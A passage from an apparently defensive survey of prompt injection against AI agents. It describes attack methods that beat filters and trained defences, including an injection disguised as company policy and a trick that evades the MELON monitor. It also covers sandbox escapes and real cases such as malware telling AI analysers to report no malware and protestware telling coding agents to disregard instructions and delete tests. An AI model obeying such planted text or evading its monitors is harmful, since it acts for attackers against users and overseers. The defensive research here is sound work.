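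| MELON | Filter using a second run | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |
| DataSentinel | Filter using a secret test phrase | Bypassed in every case |

Fixed attacks had succeeded against MetaSecAlign only 2% of the time. MetaSecAlign and SecureCAI both use preference optimisation, so SecureCAI could have a similar weakness even though fixed attacks rarely succeed against it.

The successful attacks show why the defences failed. One presented the attacker's task as a step the agent had to complete before the user's request. Repeating the user's request doesn't help against this, because the agent treats the attacker's task as part of that request. An attack that got past a filter looked like a routine company policy on record keeping. The attack on MELON included an instruction for any system that was only summarising the file to ignore the planted instructions. The agent then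 followed them in the normal run but not in the second run, where it was only summarising, so MELON found no matching tool call.

People were better attackers than the programs. On a selected set of scenarios, the human participants collectively succeeded in all of them, while the automated search succeeded in 69%. The participants produced 265 successful attacks against spotlighting and 178 against sandwiching.

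Some of these attackers had advantages that real attackers may lack. Those attacking the filters, for example, saw each filter's confidence score after every attempt. The owner of a hostile server usually gets no such score but can still watch what the agent does next. Nasr and colleagues consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers. That is a reasonable view of marking too, since both defences require few resources.

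PromptArmor was not among the 12 defences. It uses a much more capable model than the small classifiers that were broken, so it may resist attacks better. However, an injection disguised as company policy would be a harder test than any of the four fixed attacks it faced.

### When more training attacks help less

One defence against adaptive attacks is to generate many of them and train the model to resist them. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, November 2026) reports on the PIPETTE study, in which agents trained on a larger set of attacks became easier to hijack in three of four tests.

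He and colleagues used two existing programs, RL-Hammer and PISmith, to attack agents on 560 practice tasks. They then trained separate agents on all the successful attacks from each program. One training method, supervised learning, taught the agent to copy actions it had taken when no injection was present. The other, reinforcement learning, let the agent act and rewarded it for finishing the user's task without doing the attacker's.

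The trained agents then faced one fixed attack and two adaptive ones on 40 AgentDojo tasks. The table gives the highest success rate among the three attacks, with the number of training attacks in brackets. The last column is for a third collection, from PIPETTE's own attack program.

| Agent and training method | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement | 27.5% (4,282) | 47.5% (7,132) | 20.0% (8,299) |
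| Qwen3-4B, supervised | 15.0% (4,282) | 12.5% (7,132) | 2.5% (8,299) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reinforcement | 25.0% (1,671) | 27.5% (1,783) | 10.0% (2,112) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, supervised | 15.0% (1,671) | 20.0% (1,783) | 5.0% (2,112) |

The evidence that a larger collection can do harm is weak. For Llama, PISmith's collection was only 7% larger than RL-Hammer's, and the results differ by one or two tasks out of 40. For Qwen, the larger collection was worse with one training method and slightly better with the other. The claim therefore rests mainly on one comparison, 19 hijacked tasks against 11. If these were independent samples, a gap that large would arise by chance somewhat more than 5% of the time.

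The comparison is also between two training sets, so it doesn't show that training on more attacks made an agent weaker than it was before training. PIPETTE's collection was the largest and gave the best result in every row.

There is better evidence that the number of successful attacks is a poor guide to their value for training. He et al. think the older programs found a few tricks, such as telling the agent that the user's task was already finished, and repeated them in different words. Both programs had rewards or settings meant to encourage variety, but these responded to differences in wording, so an attacker could satisfy them by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text.

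### Rewarding new kinds of attack

PIPETTE instead tries to measure whether an attack uses a new strategy. A language model describes how each successful attack redirects the agent, leaving out details such as names and account numbers. A program turns the descriptions into vectors and finds a small set of recurring strategies that can be combined to reproduce them. Another model then rates how fully the known strategies explain a new attack, on a scale *E* from 0 to 1. The attacking program earns an extra reward:

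*r* = *S*(1 − *E*)

*S* is 1 if the attack works and 0 if it fails. A working attack that is almost fully explained by known strategies (*E* = 0.9) gets a reward of 0.1, while one that uses a largely new strategy (*E* = 0.2) gets 0.8. The program regularly updates its list of known strategies, so it can't keep earning the reward by repeating one discovery.

By this measure, strategies from PIPETTE's collection explained a set of unseen attacks much better than strategies from the older collections did. The score for Qwen3-4B was about 0.60, compared with about 0.20 for RL-Hammer. Nobody has checked the ratings against human judgement. The collections also differ in size, so variety may not explain the whole improvement.

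PIPETTE also changes how the defending agent learns. Before each action, the agent checks whether the latest tool output contains an attempt to redirect it, and whether every planned tool call serves the user's task. During training, a program rewards each word that the model would be more likely to produce if told to ignore the injection than if told to obey it. This gives the agent more precise feedback than a single pass or fail for the whole task.

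The extra feedback matters because an agent can resist attacks by doing less. Supervised training on RL-Hammer's attacks cut the share of ordinary tasks that Llama completed from 40.2% to 15.5%. With PIPETTE's full method, Llama completed 41.2% of them.

He and colleagues then tested the complete method against a version of Nasr and colleagues' automated search, which could make up to 248 attempts at each of the 40 tasks.

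| Model | No added defence | Another trained defence | PIPETTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.5% | 12.5% (Meta-SecAlign) | 2.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 70.0% | 30.0% (SecOPD) | 5.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 92.5% | – | 10.0% |

The attackers in this test were fairly weak. Meta-SecAlign let through 12.5% of attacks here, but 96% in Nasr and colleagues' study. The search used an attacking model that had only 4 billion parameters and was not told how PIPETTE works. The Llama agent was also hard for this model to hijack even without a defence. GPT-OSS-20B gives better evidence, because the same attacker hijacked it in 37 of 40 tasks before PIPETTE's training and in only 4 afterwards. A stronger attacker might still do much better.

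PIPETTE attacks the original model, trains it on the results and then stops, so the model can't learn from attacks that work only on the trained version. *PISmith* (2026) describes a continuous alternative at OpenAI, which trained an attacking model, GPT-Red, alongside a population of defending models. The attacker earned rewards for successful injections, and the defenders for resisting them and finishing their tasks, so each side had to keep adapting to the other.

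OpenAI used GPT-Red in training GPT-5.6 and reports that the model failed several times less often than its predecessor on the company's hardest benchmark of direct prompt injections. The result doesn't cover injections that arrive in tool outputs. Still, the approach fits a lesson Nasr and colleagues draw from image recognition, where training gave meaningful robustness only when the attacks kept improving during training.

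### Developers' own measurements

Developers also test their models before release. Anthropic uses an external red team, a live bug bounty and adaptive attackers. According to *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of its results for Claude Mythos Preview, a single injection attempt succeeded 0.1% of the time across 19 scenarios, and the success rate stayed near zero with 100 attempts, which were usually enough to succeed against Opus 4.5.

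Later models have largely kept this resistance. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had the lowest attack success rate yet on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test. It also warns that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions.

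These figures suggest that the newest models resist common injections far better than the models in most academic studies, although veganmosfet's attack on Opus 5 shows that a model with a low average can still have a serious weakness in one setting.

Security teams may also use a different version of a model than the general public does. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Approved organisations can apply for Mythos to do work that Fable might block. An attacker who hijacked a Mythos agent and used it against another company would face fewer safeguards.

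### From office work to security work

SecureCAI is the only defence in this group that was tested on security material, and its assistant analysed text without attacking or repairing anything. AgentDojo covers banking, travel, Slack messages and general office work. PIPETTE's practice tasks add shopping, software projects on GitHub and daily life.

The difference between office work and penetration testing matters most for defences that compare an action with the user's request. In office work, a request to summarise a bill gives an agent no reason to send money to a stranger, so PIPETTE's second check should catch an attempt to make it do so. In a penetration test, decoding a suspicious string, running an exploit and logging in to a newly found service can all serve the user's task.

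Vervier's fake login provider would probably pass both of PIPETTE's checks, since it needs no planted instruction and testing the login is part of the agent's task. PIPETTE stops tool outputs from setting new goals but lets them supply facts for the user's task, and this attack supplies a false one.

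## Designs that limit what a misled agent can do

Marking, filtering and training are meant to keep hostile text from misleading an agent. Other designs are built on the assumption that some of it will succeed, and use ordinary software around the model to limit the damage. For example, a firewall that blocks an outside address will block it no matter how persuasive the text was. Some of these designs restrict what the agent's commands can reach, while others keep hostile text away from the model that chooses the commands.

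### Limits on what commands can reach

The broadest limit is a disposable sandbox. Before a penetration test, a team can start a fresh virtual machine (a simulated computer running inside a real one) that contains only testing tools. The agent runs its commands there, and the team deletes the machine afterwards, along with anything an opponent left on it. The harness and its keys stay outside the virtual machine, as in Strix.

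An agent in a sandbox with open network access can still attack third parties or send data to them, so the sandbox also needs outbound network rules. A firewall can allow connections to the machines under test and drop everything else. It has to be outside the sandbox, because an opponent who takes over the sandbox could otherwise switch it off. The rules also have to cover DNS lookups, since a program can hide stolen data in the names it looks up. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) similarly warns that a hijacked agent can email secrets in a plausible message if the sandbox permits it.

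A scope check is a program in the harness that compares each requested action with the terms of the test. It can enforce rules that a firewall can't, such as a ban on guessing passwords. It works well when the agent submits a tool name and a target address in separate fields, but it is much weaker when the agent writes shell commands, because a script can assemble an address while it runs.

Progent, a research system that checks each tool call against a policy derived from the user's request, works on a similar principle. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested it on office tasks against an adaptive attacker, a language model that rewrote each injection over six rounds with feedback only on whether it had worked. Against an agent running on GPT-4o mini, the attacks succeeded 52.4% of the time without a defence and 7.7% with Progent. Progent reduced the completion rate for ordinary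 tasks by at most seven percentage points.

Short-lived credentials, such as the single-test accounts that Vervier recommends, are less useful to a thief. The client can limit these accounts to the access the test needs and have them expire when it ends. The harness can also hold a password itself and insert it only into requests to login addresses that the client has listed. Vervier's fake login provider would then not receive the password. Neither measure covers passwords that the agent discovers during the test, so the client has to change those afterwards.

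Agents that only investigate, such as those that analyze logs, can do without tools that change anything, but the tools they keep must be strictly read-only. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "find", a standard command that locates files but can also run a program on each one. The paper recommends giving the agent a purpose-built search tool instead.

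### A hostile page inside the scope

Suppose a client authorises a test of 10.0.0.0/24, the 256 addresses from 10.0.0.0 to 10.0.0.255. An intruder already controls the machine at 10.0.0.15 and has used its web page to instruct the agent to connect to 203.0.113.7, the intruder's own machine outside the network, and accept commands from it.

| Step in the attack | Limit that can stop it | How the limit can fail |
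|---|---|---|
| The agent reads the note | None of the limits above | – |
| The agent requests the connection | Scope check | A script hides the address |
| The harness is about to run the command | Human approval | The person approves it |
| The connection leaves the sandbox | Firewall | The rules have a gap |
| The intruder searches the sandbox for secrets | Isolation and short-lived credentials | The sandbox has a flaw, or a password still works |

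The firewall is the most dependable of these because it acts on the connection itself, however the agent worded the command.

The intruder can avoid both the firewall and the scope check by asking for a connection to 10.0.0.15 instead. That machine is in scope, and the attack on CAI used the same kind of connection. Only a human approval step could then stop the intruder from taking control of the sandbox. From there, the intruder could reach the other 255 addresses, some of which may have been out of reach before.

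One remedy is to give each target its own sandbox, with a firewall rule that allows connections only to that target. An intruder who took over the sandbox for 10.0.0.15 could then reach only a machine they already control. But real attackers often use one machine to break into the next, and a test divided this way could not imitate that.

### Human approval

A person can review risky commands before the harness runs them. Dev and Nath list human oversight as a feature of CHECKMATE, a penetration-testing agent, but not of two others, ARACNE and AutoAttacker.

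People are unreliable at reviewing an agent's requests for approval. In Anthropic's study, testers rejected only 13.6% of clearly dangerous requests. Two such testers reviewing independently would both approve a dangerous request about 75% of the time. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired reviewers approve unsafe actions, and that people stop reading requests they find annoying. A hijacked coding agent can also avoid asking for approval by adding a malicious package to a program's list of requirements and leaving the user to install it when the program fails to build.

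Even an alert reviewer can miss an attack if the agent's explanation is false. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this on Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. The attack put a forged tool result in the description of a malicious code change, so the agent treated the change as already inspected and harmless. All three agents asked the user before merging, but the reasoning they displayed relied on the forged result, so the merge looked safe.

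The harness could have exposed this forgery, because its log would not show the agent opening the change. Approval requests are therefore more useful if they contain facts from the harness, such as the destination of a connection or the files the agent has opened, instead of the model's account of them. Requesting approval only for rare actions, such as using a password at a new address, would also tire people less. An attacker could still choose an action that looks routine.

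### Separating reading from acting

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues propose a stricter rule, under which untrusted text that an agent has read must not be able to trigger any action with harmful consequences. They describe six design patterns that follow this rule to different degrees.

| Pattern | How it works | What hostile text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never reads the results | Nothing through the results |
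| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading untrusted text | Change the contents of a call, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Change the answer about its own document |
| Dual model | A quarantined model without tools reads the text, and a planning model handles the results only as named placeholders | Change the values behind the placeholders |
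| Code-then-execute | The planning model writes a program, which other software runs | Change the data that the program processes |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes text, such as the user's request, once it has served its purpose | Influence the steps before the deletion |

In the example, a quarantined model could read the page at 10.0.0.15 and return only a program name from a fixed list and a version number. The planning model would never receive the note, so the attack would fail at its first step. But the planner would also miss an unusual error message that pointed to a new kind of flaw, and the intruder could still supply a false version number.

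Map-reduce would suit a SOC better. If a separate model judges each log entry, a poisoned entry can't change the verdict on any other. However, a false verdict on that entry may be all the intruder wants, and judging entries separately makes it harder to recognise an attack that spans several.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply the patterns to ten case studies by reasoning about them, without measuring attack success or task completion. None of the ten is a security test. The closest is a coding assistant. In their safest design for it, a quarantined model converts outside code into a description of its functions in a strict format, with limits such as 30 characters per name. That description may be enough to use a library, but a security reviewer has to read the code itself.

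### CaMeL and the origin of data

CaMeL, a system that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, takes the code-then-execute pattern further by tracking where each piece of data came from:

1. A planning model reads only the user's request and writes a program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter, the software that runs the program, sends any untrusted text to a quarantined model, which extracts the values the program needs.
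3. The interpreter labels each value with its origin and passes the label on to anything computed from it.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy and blocks calls that break it.

For example, a user might ask the agent to email today's schedule to their boss. The program takes the boss's address from the request and the schedule from the calendar. A hostile calendar entry can change the text of the email but not its recipient. In a penetration test, a policy could forbid the agent from connecting to any address it learned from a target's web page.

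Choi and colleagues tested CaMeL with forged data instead of planted instructions. In one of their attacks, the body of an email contains what looks like a second email from a trusted sender. The agent ran on GPT-5.2 and faced 108 such attacks in AgentDojo's office tasks.

| Defence | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| None | 49.1% |
| Filter for injections (Prompt Guard 2) | 50.0% |
| Model that checks actions against the user's request (AlignmentCheck) | 45.4% |
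| Plan-then-execute (IsolateGPT) | 40.7% |
| CaMeL without policies | 25.0% |
| CaMeL with normal policies | 23.1% |
| CaMeL in strict mode | 0% |

Ordinary injections, by contrast, succeeded at most 0.7% of the time against any of these agents, including the undefended one.

CaMeL's quarantine halved the number of successful attacks, but the normal policies stopped only two more of the 108. Strict mode did much better because it also tracks indirect influence. Suppose a program runs an exploit only if a page gives a certain version number. The user supplies the exploit's target, but the decision to run it depends on the page, so strict mode marks the exploit as influenced by the page. Almost every step of a penetration test depends on the target's output in this way. Blocking all such steps would end the test, but allowing them would lose much of the protection.

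A small change to the harness can make forgery harder. Choi and colleagues added a random six-character string to each field name in structured data so that an attacker could not reproduce the names. In a separate test on six models, this cut successful forgeries from 31–43% to at most 3%. The method doesn't work for plain text, which has no field names.

Ma and colleagues tested ten defences against their adaptive attacker, and CaMeL gave the best overall protection. But on four of five models it reduced ordinary task completion more than any other defence, including two filters that cut completion by a quarter to a half.

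*AgentDyn* (2026) reports an even greater loss of usefulness on a benchmark of shopping, GitHub and everyday tasks that require an agent to adjust its plan as it goes. CaMeL stopped every attack with each of four models but completed no tasks, so its perfect security score means little.

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports better results for agents that operate a computer through its screen. The planning model writes a complete plan in advance, and the system kept up to 57% of the performance of large commercial models. But hostile pages could cause the quarantined model to return values that made the plan follow a branch the attacker preferred. Separating planning from reading did not prevent this, because every action was part of the legitimate plan.

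### AgentVisor

Ying, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentVisor*, let the agent read everything but have a second model, the visor, check each of its tool calls:

1. The agent proposes a tool call.
2. The visor receives the proposal, the developer's instructions, the user's request and a short record of earlier steps. It does not receive the web pages, emails or other material the agent has read.
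3. It checks whether this assistant may use the tool, whether the call serves the user's goal, and whether details such as the recipient match what the user asked for.
4. If the call passes, the harness runs it. If it fails, the visor explains why and the agent revises the call once. The harness then runs the revised call without checking it again.

The last step is a weakness. In the paper's formula, the agent revises the call without the hostile text. This lowers the risk, but a second check would be safer.

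In AgentDojo tests of a GPT-4o agent, AgentVisor cut the success rate of the strongest of seven fixed attacks from 45.1% to 0.7%. The other six succeeded less than 4% of the time even without a defence, so they were a weak test. The agent completed 85% of ordinary tasks with or without AgentVisor. The paper's headline performance loss of 1.45 percentage points is the average of this result and a 2.9-point loss on simple language tasks.

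When AgentVisor let the agent revise bad calls, the agent completed 66.7% of users' tasks under attack, compared with 13.3% when AgentVisor only blocked those calls. Ordinary tasks took about 40% longer with AgentVisor.

Ying and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack, but it only added text telling the visor to skip its security check. A better attacker would use false facts to make a harmful call look like part of the user's task. Choi and colleagues found that AlignmentCheck, which also compares actions with the user's request, did little against such attacks. AgentVisor may do better because its visor doesn't read the forged text.

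In the penetration-testing example, the visor should reject a connection to 203.0.113.7 if the user's request states the scope. A few lines of ordinary code could check the address against that scope more reliably. The visor would be more useful for rules that are hard to express in code, but it might well approve a connection to 10.0.0.15.

### Can a penetration test follow a fixed plan?

One objection to these designs is that a penetration tester can't know its commands in advance. Wang and colleagues judge that 34 of the 41 defences they reviewed can't handle tasks where the next step depends on what the agent reads.

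Progent's effect on task completion depends on the kind of task. It reduced completion only slightly on the office tasks that Ma and colleagues used, but completion fell below 30% in Wang and colleagues' benchmark, where the tasks depend on what the agent reads. Ma and colleagues also found that attacks work better when the user's request is more open-ended. Without a defence, a fixed attack on GPT-4o mini succeeded 87.5% of the time when the user let outside text decide what to do, compared with 43.3% and 63.9% for more precise requests. Progent resisted attacks on the open-ended requests partly because it often permitted only read-only tools for them. A request to find whatever is wrong with a server is also very open-ended, but read-only tools would not be enough to carry it out.

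The objection is much weaker against sandboxes, firewalls and short-lived credentials. A firewall can stop a command from reaching an outside address even if nobody predicted the command. These limits therefore suit penetration testing best. Quarantined models and planned programs suit narrower jobs, such as extracting fields from alerts or writing a report from confirmed findings.

CaMeL, Progent and AgentVisor were tested on office work, shopping, coding and similar tasks, so their completion rates may not carry over to security work. The evidence from security tasks concerns simpler limits. CAI's layered defence, which included a sandbox, and Santos-Grueiro's authorisation check both did well, but only against fixed attacks. Wu and Nita-Rotaru's separate analysis of code without comments faced an adaptive attacker, and its results varied widely between detectors.

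### Flaws in sandboxes

Sandboxes have vulnerabilities of their own. NIST's *CVE-2026-39861 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes an escape from Claude Code's sandbox that used a symbolic link, a file that redirects to another location. Code inside the sandbox could create a link to a location outside the project folder. When Claude Code's main process, which ran outside the sandbox, later wrote to a path that included the link, it changed files outside the folder without asking the user. Neither the sandboxed code nor the main process could have done this alone. To exploit the flaw reliably, an attacker needed a prompt injection to start the code, so the sandbox could fail during the kind of attack it was meant to contain.

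According to NIST's *CVE-2026-25725 Detail* (2026), an earlier flaw left a settings file outside the sandbox's protection if the file was missing when Claude Code started. Malicious code could create the file and add commands that would run with the user's privileges at the next start. Anthropic has fixed both flaws. GitLab's *CVE-2026-55607* (2026) describes another escape, published in July, in which a malicious code repository could lead to changes in files that the user's command line runs at startup.

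In all three cases, a trusted program outside the sandbox acted on something untrusted code had changed or created. Pillar Security's attack on Codex worked the same way. A disposable virtual machine that shares no folders with the user's computer removes most of these routes. Some risk remains, because virtual machines can have flaws too and the team still has to copy the results out. Copying only plain text and opening it with software that can't run commands makes that last step safer.

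An escape also does less harm if the virtual machine runs on a separate computer with its own firewall and no long-lived passwords, because the attacker finds little to steal there. On a developer's laptop, the same escape could expose everything the developer has access to.

### False verdicts and decoys inside the scope

None of these limits stops an opponent who wants the agent to do nothing. Suppose the intruder at 10.0.0.15 replaces the note with a false version number and writes in a log that the owner has fixed all known flaws. The agent tests a little, believes the evidence and reports that the machine is secure. It never leaves the scope, uses a password or runs a risky command, so the firewall, the scope check and the human reviewer have nothing to block. A quarantined model would pass on the false version number in the correct format. CaMeL could label the number as coming from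 the target, but almost everything else in the report would carry the same label.

In their tests, Wang and colleagues found that Progent and other defences that check actions were good at stopping unauthorised tool calls but did little when an attack corrupted the reasoning behind a permitted call.

A decoy inside the scope causes a similar problem, because a scope check would have allowed every tool call to AgentSnare's decoy. None of the 41 defences that Wang and colleagues reviewed protects against attacks that waste an agent's time or money. A spending limit caps the cost, but the agent may reach it before finding the real flaw.

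An agent's false report of a break-in is easier to catch than its false report that a machine is secure. If the agent reports a break-in, a separate program can repeat the exploit and look for a secret that the client placed on the real machine, which a decoy would not have. A report that a machine is secure contains no exploit to repeat. The harness can at least attach its own record of which services the agent tested and how, so that the client can tell a thorough search from one that ended after a single reassuring log entry. The record would not reveal a flaw that the agent tested for but missed because the server's replies were false.

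## Observations of attacks outside the laboratory

How much a company should give up to limit what a misled agent can do depends partly on how often real attackers try to mislead agents. Confirmed victims are rare so far. *Cómo pueden los ataques de inyección de prompts por correo electrónico dirigirse* (2026), a May post by the security company Darktrace, put the number for prompt injection at only a handful. Most of the other field evidence consists of failed attempts, hijacks that researchers carried out themselves, and security companies' counts of suspicious text.

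### Malware addressed to AI analysers

In early June 2025, someone in the Netherlands anonymously uploaded a malware sample called Skynet to VirusTotal, a website that checks files for malware. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) reports that the program contained a prompt injection, text instructing any AI model that read it to ignore its instructions, act as a calculator and reply that it had detected no malware.

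The injection failed when researchers at Check Point, a security company, had OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1 examine the code. Both models continued their analysis. Check Point tested only these two, though, and a weaker model might have followed the injected instructions.

Skynet was probably a prototype. It tried to read the victim's login keys but only printed them to the screen instead of sending them out. It also checked for signs of a virtual machine, an older way for malware to avoid analysis. The author may therefore have added the injection as one more trick, but Check Point could only guess at the motive. In an article reproduced by the AI Incident Database, Check Point's Eli Smadja called the malware naive but expected attackers' methods to improve.

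Another case besides Skynet is the real script with which Cloudflare began its experiment on false safety notices. But Cloudflare tested scripts it had altered itself, so its results are not evidence that the original fooled anyone.

### A maintainer's message to coding agents

Snyk's *Protestware by open source maintainer to hinder agentic coding* (2026) describes how the maintainer of jqwik, a library for testing Java programs, targeted AI agents. Version 1.10.0, released on 25 May 2026, contained text instructing them to disregard their previous instructions and delete all jqwik tests and code.

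The library printed this line whenever it ran tests, then printed control codes that erased it from a terminal before a person could read it. Coding agents and other software that captures the raw output still received the line. According to *Protestware for coding agents* (2026), a user found the line two days after the release while looking at an automatic update. The maintainer, Johannes Link, considers generative AI unethical.

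Accounts differ on whether Link warned users. *Protestware for coding agents* reports that the release notes strongly discourage using the new version with coding agents. A copy of an Ars Technica article, *Fed up with vibe coders, dev sneaks data-nuking prompt injection*, calls the change undocumented. Both accounts could be right if Link added the warning after the release.

Claude Code stopped the injection. A summary of Vermeer's Snyk post, *Protestware by open source maintainer to hinder agentic coding*, describes the real-world impact as apparently limited because some agents detected and ignored the injected line. The evidence that other agents obeyed it is much weaker. ThreatCluster's *Jqwik Developer Embeds Bot-Targeted Code Deletion in Testing Framework* (2026), an AI-written news summary, states that users lost tests and logs, but this is unconfirmed. A team that keeps its code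 under version control could easily restore deleted tests.

The attack's route matters more than any damage it caused. Many companies check that a library is the official release and contains no known malware, and jqwik would have passed both checks. *When the maintainer is the attacker* reports that version 1.10.1 made the message visible to people and less destructive, but still printed it in every test run.

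### An instruction file in a Downloads folder

Some coding agents take standing instructions from a file called AGENTS.md in their working folder. On 22 October 2026, the company Forever Security reported finding such a file in a customer's Downloads folder (David, 2026, *AGENTS.md in Downloads*). It contained instructions to install a package already known to be malicious. The company says it stopped the agent before any code ran.

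This case looks more like an ordinary criminal attack than Skynet or jqwik does, because the instruction led to known malware and the file was on a customer's computer. Similar files hijacked both Codex and Claude Code in Forever's tests, so this one might well have worked. But Forever could not determine how the file got onto the computer. It could have been part of a large campaign or a single attempt.

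### Fake error reports at real companies

The security company Tenet uses the term "agentjacking" for hijacking coding agents with fake error reports. Its August presentation on poisoned logs, described earlier, followed a June report on Sentry, whose error-reporting addresses are public by design. Muncaster (2026), in *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents*, explains that an attacker can format a fake error so that part of it resembles Sentry's own advice on fixing the problem. When a developer asks a coding agent to fix the company's unresolved errors, the agent retrieves the fake one and runs the command in it with the developer's privileges.

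Tenet reported three figures, which measure different things.

| Figure | What it counts | How Tenet obtained it |
|---|---|---|
| 2,388 | Organisations with exposed Sentry addresses | Searches of public web pages and code |
| More than 100 | Agents that acted on a fake error | Tenet's test program reported back when it ran |
| About 85% | Successful attacks across popular coding agents | Tests on agents including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex |

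It is unclear how many organisations had agents hijacked. Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) counts more than 100 hijacked agents, at organisations ranging from a Fortune 500 company to independent developers. Hackread's *Agentjacking* reported this as agents at more than 100 organisations. One organisation can have several agents, so the number of organisations may be lower.

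The hijacks appear to be real. HEAL Security's *New Agentjacking Attack Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent to Run Code* reports that the test program looked for secrets in the machine's settings, measured the size of files that often hold passwords, and sent a summary to Tenet's server. This is stronger evidence than a laboratory test because the program ran on working machines at real organisations. However, each summary proves only that the program ran. A curious developer or an automated malware scanner could also have started it, so Tenet would need other evidence to attribute each run to an agent.

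None of these figures measures the chance that an exposed organisation will have an agent hijacked. Dividing the more than 100 hijacked agents by the 2,388 organisations gives about 4%, but that would be the share of organisations affected only if Tenet had sent fake errors to all of them and each agent belonged to a different one. The 85% rate applies only once an agent has read the fake error. A real attacker also needs a developer who has connected an agent to Sentry and asks it to fix errors.

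Tenet told Sentry about the problem on 3 June. According to HEAL Security, Sentry called it "technically not defensible" at the point where Sentry receives reports, and added a filter for one specific piece of text. The known harm is limited to the information that Tenet's own program collected, but a criminal could have used the same route to steal the passwords themselves.

### Injection tools for sale

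Criminals have begun to sell tools for indirect prompt injection. In July 2026, the email-security company Proofpoint published *Notes from Underground*, which reports that sellers on closed criminal forums are developing, refining and advertising them. The advertised methods include planting instructions in calendar invitations and malicious online advertisements. Underhill (2026) reports in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that the cheapest services cost about $150 a month.

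These advertisements are good evidence that some criminals expect to make money from prompt injection, but poor evidence that the tools work, because sellers have a reason to exaggerate. Proofpoint's main findings also concern what people discuss and sell rather than successful attacks. ThreatCluster's *Cybercriminals Exploit Adversarial Prompt Injection Techniques Against AI Defenses* (2026) describes adoption as early, with attackers still mainly targeting people.

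Writing a convincing false repair procedure or disguising a malicious program takes skill. A cheap subscription tool that did this automatically, and whose developer kept updating it against the newest models, could let unskilled customers send adapted attacks to security agents. Experiments with fixed attacks would then underestimate the threat from even ordinary criminals.

### Counts of detected injections

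Security companies also count suspicious text in the traffic they monitor. Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) found that detections of longer malicious texts rose about fivefold between March and May 2026 and approached 1% of the prompts the company observed in May. That implies a rate of roughly 0.2% in March.

Check Point's web page for the report *The data and trends shaping the 2026 AI threat landscape* (2026) presents a fivefold rise in longer malicious texts as a fivefold rise in indirect prompt injections. The report itself treats length only as a clue, because long malicious texts more often arrive in documents or through agents' tools than from a user typing them. Some of the texts counted may therefore not be indirect injections.

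Part of the rise could also come from ordinary changes in how people use AI. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 2% of long prompts and never flags short ones. If long prompts grew from 10% to 50% of all prompts as more people used agents, detections would rise from 0.2% to 1% of all prompts even with no attacks. There is no evidence that this happened, but the figures alone cannot rule it out.

Google's researchers found a smaller increase over an earlier period, with malicious injection attempts rising 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, according to a press report copied by Fixed Intel. They saw few advanced attacks, such as those using the data-theft prompts that security researchers had published in 2025. Some attempts included instructions for an AI to delete every file on the user's machine, but the researchers thought these were unlikely to succeed.

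Both companies found growth, so attempts are probably becoming more common. But their figures cover different periods and kinds of text, and don't measure how often an agent followed the instructions.

### A honeypot for AI attackers

Other field studies look for agents among attackers. In *LLM Agent Honeypot*, Reworr and Volkov (2024) modified the honeypot program Cowrie to recognise these agents. They put it on ten internet addresses in several countries, gave it sensitive-sounding domain names, and listed it on search engines that hackers use to find machines.

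The honeypot sorts visitors with two tests. The first is a prompt injection placed in the login message, the output of common commands and some files. One version contains an instruction to enter a command that includes the name of the first US president, which a language model can supply but a simple attack script cannot. If the visitor complies, the honeypot displays a question about the visitor's original instructions.

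The second test is response time, because a person could also answer the question. Reworr and Volkov tested their own GPT-4o agents, which typically replied within 1.7 seconds, whereas people needed several. Most ordinary attack scripts are just as fast, so a visitor counts as a confirmed agent only if it passes both tests.

Over about three months, the honeypot recorded 8,130,731 interactions and identified eight potential AI agents. In one session, the visitor obeyed the injection with a median response time of 1.7 seconds but did not reveal its instructions. In another, the visitor also obeyed but often took more than ten seconds between commands, and Reworr and Volkov thought that this one of the eight was probably a person playing along.

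The figure of one per million counts interactions, not attackers, and a single attacker can produce thousands of interactions. The honeypot would have missed any agent that ignored the injection, and it covered only one kind of service. Attackers with more valuable targets might never have visited it.

The same tests would be less reliable now. Later laboratory experiments with honeypots found that models have become much better at recognising injections. A model that reasons for several seconds before each command could also pass for a person.

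### Later sightings of AI attackers

Pasquini and colleagues have since put a few of their fingerprinting decoys on the internet. By November 2026, these had recorded attacks by real agents, including one that a decoy identified as DeepSeek-V4.1 running in DeepSeek's own harness. The researchers had tested neither the model nor the harness in the laboratory. They describe such findings as sparse and do not estimate how common AI attackers are.

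Some observations of AI use in attacks depended on an attacker's mistake. Pasquini and colleagues describe a campaign, reported in July 2026 by Palo Alto Networks' research team Unit 42, in which the attacker accidentally exposed logs and settings. These showed that the attacks used a DeepSeek model and a harness called Hermes Agent. Check Point reports that one developer used AI to write 88,000 lines of malware in under a week, and that only an operator's mistake revealed the AI use. Attackers who make no such mistakes are less likely to appear in these reports.

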